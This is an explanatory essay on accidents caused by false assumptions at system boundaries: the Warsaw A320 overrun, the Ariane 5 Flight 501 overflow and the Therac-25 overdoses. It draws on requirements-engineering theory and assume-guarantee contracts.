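# Accidents caused by invalid assumptions at system boundaries, from Ariane 5 to the 737 MAX, and what they imply for reusing general-purpose AI models

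## Components, their environments and the assumptions between them

Engineers build large systems from components, and each component depends on assumptions about surroundings that its makers do not control. If one of those assumptions is false, the system can kill people even though every component works as specified. Accidents of this kind have happened in aviation, spaceflight and medicine. Reuse makes them more likely because it moves a component away from the surroundings its makers knew, but they also happen to products in ordinary service.

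### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) reconstructs the landing second by second.

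An A320 slows down on the runway using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy the remaining lift and press the wheels down. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could cause a crash, so the designers allowed full deployment only when measurements from the landing gear indicated a landing. The spoilers would extend if the shock-absorbing struts of both main legs carried at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both legs turned faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). The reversers would deploy only if the struts carried the required load, whatever the wheel speed. The wheel brakes did not depend on the strut load, but they worked only if the wheels were turning.

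The crew had been warned of windshear, an abrupt change of wind over a short distance, and flew the approach about 20 knots fast, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The wind had since swung round behind them, but the tower was still passing on older readings. At touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly right to counter the crosswind, and the right main leg touched the runway first, 770 metres past the threshold. The left leg registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the wings carried too much of the weight for both struts to compress. The crew had felt the right wheels touch, believed the aircraft was down, and tried the brakes and reversers without effect. The spoilers and reversers deployed once the left strut compressed, and the wheel brakes took hold about four seconds later. The remaining 1,275 metres were too short,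 and the aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots.

The Warsaw commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes, since they could still have abandoned the landing and gone around. It also blamed the braking logic, which the crew could not override, and an operations manual that lacked proper figures for the extra runway a fast landing needs. A bad assumption was therefore only part of the cause, but earlier braking could plausibly have prevented the overrun. The commission calculated that the aircraft needed roughly 310 metres more runway than it had, and it covered 755 metres between the first touch and the left leg's contact while slowing only from 170 to 154 knots over the ground. The investigators found the aircraft in working order.

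A *component* is a hardware or software part of a system that someone builds or buys as a unit and may use in several systems. At Warsaw, the component is the logic that controls when spoilers and reversers may deploy. The *system boundary* separates what engineers are designing or assessing from what they have to take as given. A component's *operating environment* is everything outside the boundary that affects the component. An *environmental assumption* is a statement about that environment that must be true for the component to be safe, such as "an aircraft that has landed puts at least 6,300 kg on each main strut".

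A component's environment includes more than the word suggests. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) includes the pilot, the airframe, the engines, the landing gear, the atmosphere and the runways in the environment of an avionics system. The boundary between system and environment also depends on what is being built. For developers of an operating system's kernel, the programs that run on top of it are part of the environment, though a user would call the kernel, the programs and the hardware one computer.

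Engineers can miss hazards when they leave relevant parts of the environment out of their analysis. *From Worlds to Machines* (van Lamsweerde) uses a car handbrake controller as its running example. The controller releases the brake when the engine speeds up, because that normally means the driver wants to leave. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so the brake could release unexpectedly. An engineer who excludes the air conditioning as unrelated to brakes will miss this hazard. Aviation certification reflects the same concern. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

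### Facts, specification and requirement

The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave this dependence a precise form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave sums up the paper's lesson about requirements by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters to them. The relation is short:

W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to hold in the world. S is the specification, which sets out for the builder how the machine must behave at its interface, in terms of the signals it can read and the actions it can take. W stands for facts about the world that hold whether or not anyone installs the machine; the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary based on the paper, calls them domain knowledge or domain assumptions. The turnstile symbol means that R follows from W and S together by logic alone, as Jackson insists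 it must. If the step needed some further fact about the environment, that fact would belong in W, where somebody could check it.

His own example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the software can only read a sensor and switch a motor. The design therefore relies on two facts about the lift. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch low, which is good enough. In a shaft where the car coasts 12 inches, the same software will stop it 3.75 inches too high while still meeting its specification.

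For the reversers at Warsaw, the argument runs like this:

- R: when the pilot selects reverse thrust, the reversers deploy if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.
- S: when the pilot selects reverse thrust, the reversers deploy if and only if both strut switches are closed.
- W: both strut switches are closed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

R follows from W and S, and testing the logic against S would have found no fault. But W contains two assumptions. The first, that closed switches mean the aircraft is on the runway, protects against deployment in the air, and it was true. The second, that an aircraft on the runway closes both switches, was false for nine seconds, so R failed even though S held.

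Warsaw has become a standard teaching example, usually in a simpler form. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) write that the reversers depended on pulses from the turning wheels and stayed locked because the wheels slid on a wet runway without turning. Carnegie Mellon University's *Gathering Requirements*, a set of course slides, gives much the same account. The logical point still holds, but in the official description the reversers depend on the struts alone. Residual lift and a slight bank kept the reversers locked, so a better wheel sensor would not have helped.

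A harder problem is deciding what "landed" means. The right leg touched down at 770 metres, the nose leg at 1,028 and the left leg at 1,525, and any of these could be called the landing. Jackson warns against building specifications on everyday nouns whose instances people cannot reliably recognise, such as "flight", since it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is one. The A320's designers had to replace the vague idea of landing with something measurable. In most landings the two coincide closely enough that nobody notices the difference.

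When the argument from W and S to R fails, Godfrey and colleagues list three possible repairs: strengthen the specification, establish more about the environment, or weaken the requirement. The Warsaw commission's advice to Airbus concerned the specification. It asked the manufacturer to study an emergency control that would deploy spoilers and reversers whatever the landing gear indicated. Such a control would depend on its own assumption about the environment, that no pilot would use it in the air.

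### Contracts between a component and its environment

The relation above describes one machine in one world. A component sold to several customers needs a specification that applies in different environments, and engineers have developed the *assume-guarantee contract* for this purpose. The contract is a pair (A, G), where A describes the environment the component requires and G describes what the component delivers in any environment that satisfies A. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, 2018) sets out the mathematical theory.

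The contract splits the work between two organisations. The *supplier*, which makes the component, has to show that the component delivers G in every environment that satisfies A. The *integrator*, which builds the component into a system for a particular use, has to show that the real environment satisfies A. Both are needed for any assurance that the component will deliver G in that environment.

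Godfrey and colleagues use a level crossing as an example in their lectures. The controller starts to lower the gate when a train is 200 metres away, and the gate takes 10 seconds to come down. The guarantee, G, is that the gate is down when the train arrives. The assumption, A, must therefore include a speed limit of 20 metres per second (200 metres in 10 seconds), or 72 km/h. If an operator installs the same controller on a line where trains run at 144 km/h, a train arrives after five seconds, when the gate is only half lowered. The supplier has still met the contract, because the train was going faster than A allows.

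On one reading, such a contract (A, G) means only that if A holds, then G holds. A component whose environment violates A therefore fulfils its contract whatever it does. On a stricter reading, an environment that violates A is incompatible with the component, and nobody may combine the two. The stricter reading is the useful one for safety work, because the accidents happen when the environment violates A.

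Contracts cover only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and mathematics cannot remove that limit. The lecturers also ask whether cars already on the crossing have time to clear it before the gate falls, which the speed limit and the gate's timing don't determine. Jackson's explanation is that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, whereas a computer's instruction set, which engineers designed to be unambiguous, has very few. New equipment also changes how people around it behave, so an assumption that was true at installation can be false a year later.

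### Reliability and safety

A component can therefore be reliable but unsafe. It is *reliable* if it consistently does what its specification demands, and *safe* if using it causes no harm. A component can also be safe but unreliable, like a lift that stays still at the slightest sign of a fault.

Engineers once had some excuse for treating reliability and safety as the same thing. Leveson (2017) explains in *The Therac-25* that when machines were mostly electromechanical, designers could test them almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before they entered service. That left random wear as the main cause of failure, so a reliable machine was for practical purposes a safe one. Software does not wear out, but its design flaws are present from the start, and whether they hurt anyone depends on what the software controls. She concludes that safety is a property of the system in which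 software runs, and that nobody can judge it from the software alone.

The available counts support this. *tl;dr* (Kang and Shaw, 2024) cites a US National Academies study that traced only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the code, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident in modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the implementation against its specification, and that every failure, including the 737 MAX crashes, goes back to requirements that nobody had properly validated. *AutoReq* (2017), a paper on requirements for control systems, cites an aerospace project in which wrong facts about the world made up 49% of requirements errors.

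These figures measure different things, and all of them depend on how someone classified each case. Jackson lists the overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, under straightforward programming errors, while Leveson stresses that the same flaws had been harmless in an earlier machine with different hardware. Both can be right, because an accident may need both a flaw in the code and a change in its surroundings. A count that records such an accident under one cause omits the other. The 3% is better read as a sign that correct code is far from enough to prevent accidents than as a measure of how much bugs matter.

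### Interlocks, redundancy and common causes

The braking logic at Warsaw was an *interlock*, a device that physically or logically prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions hold. The designer of an interlock has to decide whether it is worse to allow the action too early or to block it for too long. The A320's designers were more concerned about deployment in the air. Their choice was reasonable, but it left pilots with no way to correct the opposite error.

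The spoilers had some *redundancy*, meaning more than one way of getting the same job done. Either load on the struts or speed at the wheels would release them. Redundancy works well when failures are independent. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each route fails in one landing in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both routes fail together once in a million landings. If the same circumstance makes both fail, the figure is closer to one in a thousand. When several parts fail at once from one shared cause, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*, and redundancy gives little protection against it.

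Speed seems to have been the shared cause at Warsaw. It left enough lift on the wings to keep the left strut extended. Together with standing water and worn tyres, it also caused aquaplaning, in which a tyre rides on a film of water and loses its grip. The commission thought this had probably begun at the start of the rollout. The two routes measured different quantities, so they had the *diversity* that Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a common defence in critical systems, but both quantities came from the same wheels pressing on the same runway. Civil aviation also requires that no single fault may lead to catastrophe, but that rule does not cover a landing in which no part was faulty.

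### Four kinds of assumption

Assumptions differ in who could have checked them. Van Lamsweerde separates natural laws, which engineers can rely on, from two kinds of statement that they cannot rely on. *Domain hypotheses* describe conditions that usually hold, such as "handbrakes are never used below –50°". *Expectations* prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as a driver pressing the accelerator to start. Expectations need extra work because someone may have to write a procedure and make sure people follow it.

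The accidents fall into four groups according to what the false assumption was about. In the first, a component works only if its inputs stay within a certain range, like the code that Ariane 5 inherited from the slower-accelerating Ariane 4. In the second, a component depends on a safeguard in other equipment and becomes dangerous when an integrator leaves that equipment out; the Therac-25 is the best-known case. In the third, a person must respond in a particular way within a particular time, as with the 737 MAX. In the fourth, systems must agree on units of measurement, how long the equipment will run without a restart, or how each installation is configured. The Warsaw accident is closest to the first group, although its strut signals were accurate and within range and the error was in what they were taken to mean. It also depended on how the crew flew, since the logic worked far better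 for a landing at normal speed.

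## Input values outside the expected range: Ariane 5 Flight 501

Ariane 5, the European Space Agency's successor to the Ariane 4 rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996 from Kourou in French Guiana. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, it swerved off course, broke up and exploded. Nobody was hurt, but Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at 1.9 billion French francs (about $370 million) and a year's delay. Software shared with Ariane 4 had tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it, although the number had always fitted on Ariane 4.

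The agency and its French counterpart, CNES, appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, Lions (1996), *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, rests on unusually good evidence. Searchers recovered both navigation units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators retrieved the circumstances of the failure from the units' memories. Simulations with the flight's real trajectory then reproduced the sequence of events.

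### From the countdown to the explosion

The component at the centre of the accident was the inertial reference system (SRI, from its French initials). It uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate which way the launcher is pointing and how it is moving, and sends the results to the on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran in parallel as a standby so that the on-board computer could switch to it if the active unit failed.

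Before launch, an SRI aligns itself by finding the direction of gravity and, from the Earth's rotation, the direction of north. The alignment function assumes that the launcher is standing still in a known position. Once the launcher moves, the function treats real motion as sensor error, and its results are meaningless. On Flight 501, it was still set to run for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

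The reason was a requirement that the Board dated to more than ten years earlier. On Ariane 4, the SRIs entered flight mode with nine seconds left in the countdown. With five seconds left, the launcher began operations that took hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two points, they wanted to resume it quickly, but a normal alignment took 45 minutes or more and could make them miss a short launch window. Engineers therefore let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. The feature proved useful once, on Flight 33 in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, and the Board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

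The alignment function calculates a quantity called horizontal bias, or BH, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the SRI senses. Ariane 5 accelerated harder than Ariane 4 at the start and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast, and BH rose far above the expected values. The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, and 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, the value became too large to fit.

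The rest took less than three seconds:

1. The failed conversion caused an *operand error*, a type of software exception, in the standby SRI, and its processor shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active SRI shut down for the same reason. The on-board computer had no working unit to switch to.
3. The active SRI sent out a diagnostic bit pattern, which the on-board computer processed as flight data.
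4. The on-board computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The launcher turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air. The aerodynamic load tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

### The conversion worked through

A 64-bit floating-point number can represent values far outside the range of a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from -32,768 to 32,767. Software that converts a physical quantity into such an integer usually first divides it by a fixed step, so the integer counts steps.

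Suppose that one step stands for 0.01 units of bias. The largest bias that fits is then 327.67. Suppose also that BH peaks at 120 on Ariane 4 and at five times that on Ariane 5:

- Ariane 4: 120 / 0.01 = 12,000, which fits.
- Ariane 5: 600 / 0.01 = 60,000, which is above 32,767 and causes an operand error.

These values are invented because the Board's public report gives neither the step nor the value that BH reached. It also gives no exact relation between BH and velocity, so the factor of five was chosen for convenience.

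A programmer can guard against the error by *clamping* the number, which means replacing anything above the limit with the limit itself. In the example, 60,000 would become 32,767. In *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management*, palm123 (2020), a contributor to the French site LinuxFr.org, reproduces lines that he presents as the SRI's source code, but does not say where he got them. In these lines, the program clamps the vertical bias at both ends of the range but converts the horizontal bias without a check. If the lines are authentic, protecting the horizontal bias would have taken a few lines like those the programmers had already written for the vertical bias.

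A clamped BH would have been wrong but probably harmless, because nothing needed the alignment results after lift-off. Le Lann, however, writes that the SRI sent BH to the on-board computer, where it determined the nozzle commands. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of the Board, which had examined the code and described BH as an internal result of a function that served no purpose in flight.

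### Why the conversion had no protection

The omission was deliberate. The project had set a target of 80% for the SRI processor's maximum load, and every extra check added to that load. Engineers therefore examined each operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that could cause an operand error. They protected four but left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels made this decision together.

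The software thus depended on the launcher never flying in a way that pushed BH out of range while the alignment function was running. This assumption was true for Ariane 4, whose trajectory in the first 40 seconds could not bring BH to the limit. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. It also concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values BH could take after lift-off. So the designers seem to have been right about Ariane 4 without having shown it, and they left no calculation that a later engineer could have repeated with Ariane 5's numbers.

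The decision was also hard to find. The Board saw no direct reference in the source code to the reasons for it, and thought the volume of project documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had meant to hide it.

### A shutdown rule for random faults

The failed conversion contributed to the loss of the launcher because the SRI's specification required the unit to respond to every exception by reporting the failure on the data bus, storing the details in memory and stopping the processor. Once stopped, the SRI could not restart in flight because working out the launcher's attitude from scratch was too difficult.

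The rule makes sense for random hardware faults. If a chip fails in one unit, the other unit's chip is almost certainly still working, and a quick shutdown lets the on-board computer switch units before bad data can do any damage. But a design fault is in both units, and here both also received nearly the same inputs at the same time, so the standby gave no protection. The two SRIs were identical, whereas the two routes for releasing the spoilers at Warsaw at least measured different quantities. Le Lann points out that a third or fourth identical SRI would have stopped too.

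The Board observed that the rule had switched off two healthy units. It blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random failures and assuming software was correct until someone showed a fault in it, not the supplier, which had followed its specification. It recommended assuming instead that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.

The Board also wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates after an error, and engineers to confine exceptions, where feasible, to the task that raised them. Confining the exception would probably have been enough to prevent the loss of Flight 501, because the error arose in a task that was not needed, and stopping only that task should have left the attitude calculation running. A better check on the data bus would have helped less, because the on-board computer would still have had no attitude data after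 rejecting the diagnostic pattern. The Board considered the loss inevitable once both units had stopped.

### How the assumption escaped the tests

Ariane 5's engineers tested the flight control system in stages, from single items of equipment up to the whole system. Each stage was supposed to cover what the previous one could not. None of them detected the error in the SRI.

The first gap was in the SRI's specification, where the partners agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory data. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against physical conditions, even beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. Engineers could have run such a test on the ground by mounting the unit on a turntable to imitate the launcher's rotation and feeding it artificial accelerometer signals. The Board was confident that this would have exposed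 the fault.

The second opportunity came at the simulation facility run by the programme's *industrial architect*, the company responsible for the whole launcher and its integration. Its engineers ran many *closed-loop* simulations, in which the on-board computer's commands change the simulated flight and data from that flight feed back into the computer. Much of the equipment was real, but software models replaced the two SRIs. The engineers used a real SRI only for electrical and low-level communication tests.

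The project had originally planned to put real SRIs in the loop and feed them simulated sensor signals. In 1992 it dropped the plan, for four reasons:

- The SRIs would already have passed their own qualification.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate failures of the SRI only with a model.
- The SRI worked in cycles of 1 millisecond and the simulator in cycles of 6, which complicated the connection.

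The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but considered the decision risky. A system test also has to show that the parts work together in their new application, which neither separate qualification nor earlier service on Ariane 4 could show. The Board thought the project should have accepted less precise signals and demonstrated the accuracy of the guidance by other means.

The two decisions made each other worse. A model of the SRI behaves only as its developers expect the real unit to behave, so it could not reproduce an overflow they did not know about. The model was an adequate substitute only if earlier tests had covered the real unit's behaviour in flight, but those tests had not simulated the flight.

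### A declaration of each device's limits

The Board noticed that the SRI's specification, besides lacking Ariane 5's trajectory, did not list the operational restrictions that followed from how the supplier had built the unit. The Board called such a list a "declaration of limitation" and said it should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. It believed that a declaration would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

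The limit on BH arose in the implementation, where one person chose a 16-bit format and another left out a check. It was not a customer requirement, and an integrator who reads only the requirements cannot discover such a limit, so the supplier has to state it. In an assume-guarantee contract, that statement would be the assumption. Safety manuals now serve a similar purpose for safety components.

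To be useful, a declaration also has to be worded in terms the integrator can check. "BH must stay below 32,768 steps" would have meant little to an engineer planning a trajectory, because BH is internal to the alignment function. The supplier would have had to translate the limit into something the integrator could look up, such as the greatest permissible horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds of flight.

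Several of the Board's recommendations add detail to the proposal. Suppliers should make every restriction on use explicit to a review board. Reviewers should identify the implicit assumptions that the code makes about incoming values and compare them with those restrictions. Specifications and test requirements should include trajectory data. This data is essential because a declared limit helps only if someone can compare it with the actual value.

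### The dispute over the lesson

Computer scientists argued for years about the lessons of Flight 501. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the failure an error in the specification of reused software. In design by contract, programmers attach checkable conditions to each routine, including *preconditions*, which state what must be true of the input before the routine runs. Jézéquel and Meyer proposed that the conversion routine should have had the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. In Eiffel, the programming language that Meyer designed and his company sold, this line is part of the program, and tools can copy it into the documentation.

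"Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane" answers "probably yes" to the question of whether explicit preconditions would have prevented the crash. Testers could have switched the checks on and might have caught the error. The paper considers it more important that a competent quality team would have compared every precondition with every use of the routine, and would have immediately seen that Ariane 5 violated this one. It concedes that the checks would probably have been off in flight to save processor time. Leaving them on would not have helped, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and the SRI was designed to shut down after any exception.

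Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software for fighter aircraft at Lockheed Martin, answered them in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997). He broke the argument about reviewers into steps that all had to succeed. Somebody had to write the precondition and get it right. Reviewers with the right expertise had to read the code, give this precondition enough attention among many others, and have the information to judge it. He doubted every step. The developers thought an overflow was unlikely, so they might not have written the precondition. Even the proposed precondition has no lower bound, although a large negative number would also fail to convert. Above all, the reviewers at the supplier would not have had Ariane 5's trajectory.

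The Board's findings most strongly support his last point. Because the specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, the supplier's reviewers could not have calculated the highest BH the rocket would reach. Turning on the checks during tests would also have achieved nothing, since no test fed that trajectory to a real SRI. His first doubt is weaker, because the engineers had already identified BH as one of seven variables at risk, so they knew about the limit when they decided not to guard it. A precondition written then would have recorded the limit where a later team could find it.

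Jézéquel and Meyer were also too generous to the original analysis. They defended the missing check by arguing that engineers who have proved a condition impossible need not check for it, but the Board found no sign of a proof or of the trajectory data it would have needed. They also excused the testing because no amount of testing can show that a program has no errors. But a simulation of the planned flight, an ordinary test for a launcher, would have caught this error. In a letter reprinted with the online version of their article, the software consultant Tom DeMarco wrote that almost no other defence would have been likely to catch the problem, but the Board named two tests that could have. Garlington was right that an integrated test could have caught it with no change to the code or the programming language.

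Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language in which the SRI's software was written, accepted the case for clear interface requirements but found the claim about Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". He thought almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash. Jézéquel, who collected these comments online, replied that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. This claim is more modest than the article's "probably yes" and close to what the Board had recommended. Another participant, the software engineer Wes Groleau, made the connection explicit. He read the declaration of limitation as a third step, after stating the requirements and building the solution, in which engineers write down the restrictions their design has created. He expected any such list to be incomplete,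 but thought that writing one *might* have prevented the failure.

The Board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the SRI's software, but Le Lann disagreed that software engineering was at fault. He argued that the range of BH depends on how the launcher flies, which is a matter of physics that programmers have no special ability to judge. Someone responsible for the whole system, in his view, should have worked out the range and given it to them. He added that if an electronic circuit with the same 16-bit limit had done the conversion, the launcher would have crashed in the same way and investigators would have blamed the hardware.

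The thought experiment is persuasive, and the Board's facts support it, because the supplier followed its specification and the integrator took part in leaving the trajectory out of it. But Le Lann overstates his disagreement with the Board when he writes that its recommendations deal almost exclusively with software engineering. The Board also recommended including trajectory data in specifications, testing the complete system with real equipment, and making authority among the partners clearer.

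*The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, a later note by Le Lann, went further and argued for a single cause, which was that nobody had specified that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. If someone had, the function would have been off and the overflow could not have happened. The next two flights, 502 and 503, flew with it switched off after lift-off, and the SRI failure did not recur. This shows that switching the function off was enough to prevent the failure, but not that leaving it on was the only cause. Protecting BH would also have saved the flight, and a rule that stopped only the failing task very probably would have too. The decision to withhold the trajectory also did not follow from the decision to keep the function, so the causes do not trace back to one starting point.

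Le Lann also held that Ariane 5's engineers would naturally have known that the function was unnecessary. Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board, was less sure. According to *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005), O'Halloran later wrote that when engineers set the SRI's requirements, they may not have been able to foresee that Ariane 5 would have no use for quick realignment, because the design decisions that made it redundant may have come later. If so, even a careful specification could have been correct when it was written, and someone would have had to revise it when the countdown changed.

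According to O'Halloran's history of the SRI, the original unit had mechanical gyroscopes and software in assembly language. Engineers rebuilt it with laser gyroscopes and rewrote the software in Ada, but kept a calculation that probably made sense only for the mechanical version. The Board found that the rewritten software was practically the same on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, so Ladkin's conclusion that the project reused old requirements but no old software is right only about the assembly code. The calculation that failed on Flight 501 may therefore have been unnecessary on Ariane 4 as well, where it ran on many flights without causing trouble.

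## A hardware safeguard that was left out: the Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, began selling the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in late 1982. AECL reused code from two earlier machines but left out many of the hardware interlocks that had protected patients on those machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses of radiation, and three of them died from the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account, draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

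### Two beams from one machine

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons into a beam that can destroy tumours. The electron beam treated tissue near the surface of the body. To reach deeper tumours, the machine fired the electrons at a target, which gave off X-rays.

In electron mode, the computer set the beam's energy between 5 and 25 million electron volts, and magnets swept the narrow beam across the treatment area to spread the dose. In X-ray mode, the energy was always 25 million electron volts, and a cone-shaped *flattener* evened out the X-rays. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that this mode needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as in electron mode.

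A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. One position held the scanning magnets for electrons, and another held the target and flattener for X-rays. Both had an ion chamber, a detector that measured the dose. The third position, called *field-light*, held a mirror and was meant only for aiming. It had no ion chamber, because nobody expected a beam there.

If the machine produced the X-ray current while the turntable was in either of the other positions, a deadly, concentrated electron beam could reach the patient. A typical treatment dose is about 200 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people exposed. In simulations of one accident, the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across.

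### What AECL left to the software

AECL had developed the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 with the French company CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, while the Therac-20 produced both X-rays and electron beams. Both were older CGR accelerators with a computer added for convenience. The hardware could work without the computer and kept its usual interlocks. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored electron-beam scanning, and mechanical interlocks checked the rest of the machine.

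AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. The computer positioned the turntable and used signals from three small switches to check its position. AECL decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection because the computer could monitor the machine. Leveson and Turner note that other companies were making the same choice, either to save money or because they trusted software more than hardware.

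One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program and borrowing Therac-20 routines for electron mode. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowed routines until investigators found the same fault in both machines.

### The six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. The doses in the table are later estimates, and they are uncertain because clinics that recreated the faults measured very different amounts.

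| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Unknown; AECL suspected a switch |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | No figure; probably much lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer and surgery; survived | Unknown |
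| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications five months later | Data-entry fault |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died three weeks later | Data-entry fault |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April; also had terminal cancer | Counter fault |

### The correction that came too quickly

The Therac-25 concurrently ran several software tasks that communicated through shared variables in memory. This can create a *race condition*, in which the result depends on the order in which the tasks happen to act.

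At the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, the same operator treated both victims. Each time she typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. From AECL's description of the code, Leveson and Turner reconstruct what happened:

1. The operator typed "x". The data-entry routine loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
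2. She moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard task recorded that data entry was complete.
3. She moved the cursor back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the 8 seconds were over. The screen now showed electron mode.
4. The data-entry routine missed the change because it looked for edits only while setting the first magnet.
5. Another task read the new mode correctly and moved the turntable to the electron position.
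6. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets, found data entry marked as complete and moved on. Nothing in the software seems to have compared the beam settings with the position of the turntable.

The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator started the treatment. The machine stopped almost at once with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The intense beam had overloaded the ion chamber, so the display showed only 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. Such stops were common, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In March the Tyler operator pressed "P" to proceed, as operators normally did, and this gave the patient a second dose. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear him.

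After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. An AECL engineer failed to reproduce it until Hager told him how fast to type. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients in the two years before the first accident. Slow typing had kept the fault hidden, but the operator gradually became quicker at the keyboard during that time. The fault could then appear even though nobody had changed the machine.

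### The counter that returned to zero

The Yakima accident of January 1987 had a different cause. The patient was due to receive 86 rads. The operator checked the alignment with the turntable in the field-light position and then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the X-ray position.

While the machine prepared for treatment, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a variable called Class3 on every pass. Another task checked the turntable only when Class3 was not zero. Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0. As a result, the software skipped the check on every 256th pass.

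The Class3 counter must have rolled over to zero during many ordinary treatments. The rollover caused harm when the operator gave the "set" command at the moment the counter reached zero. The software then found no fault and turned on the beam with the mirror still in its path. The display showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed "P". AECL estimated that each attempt delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads.

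As on Ariane 5, a number became too large for its format. The error on Ariane raised an exception that shut down the unit, whereas Class3 wrapped round silently to zero, the one value that meant "no check needed". The program had no need to count, because it only had to record whether a check was due. Leveson and Turner report that AECL corrected the error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

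### Blown fuses in Chicago

News of the Tyler accidents reached hospitals that used the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre of the University of Chicago, tried to reproduce the error on his machine and at first could not. He had noticed, though, that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then not at all for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced them to the same fault that had caused the Tyler overdoses. On the Therac-20, independent circuits had kept the beam from turning on when the fault occurred.

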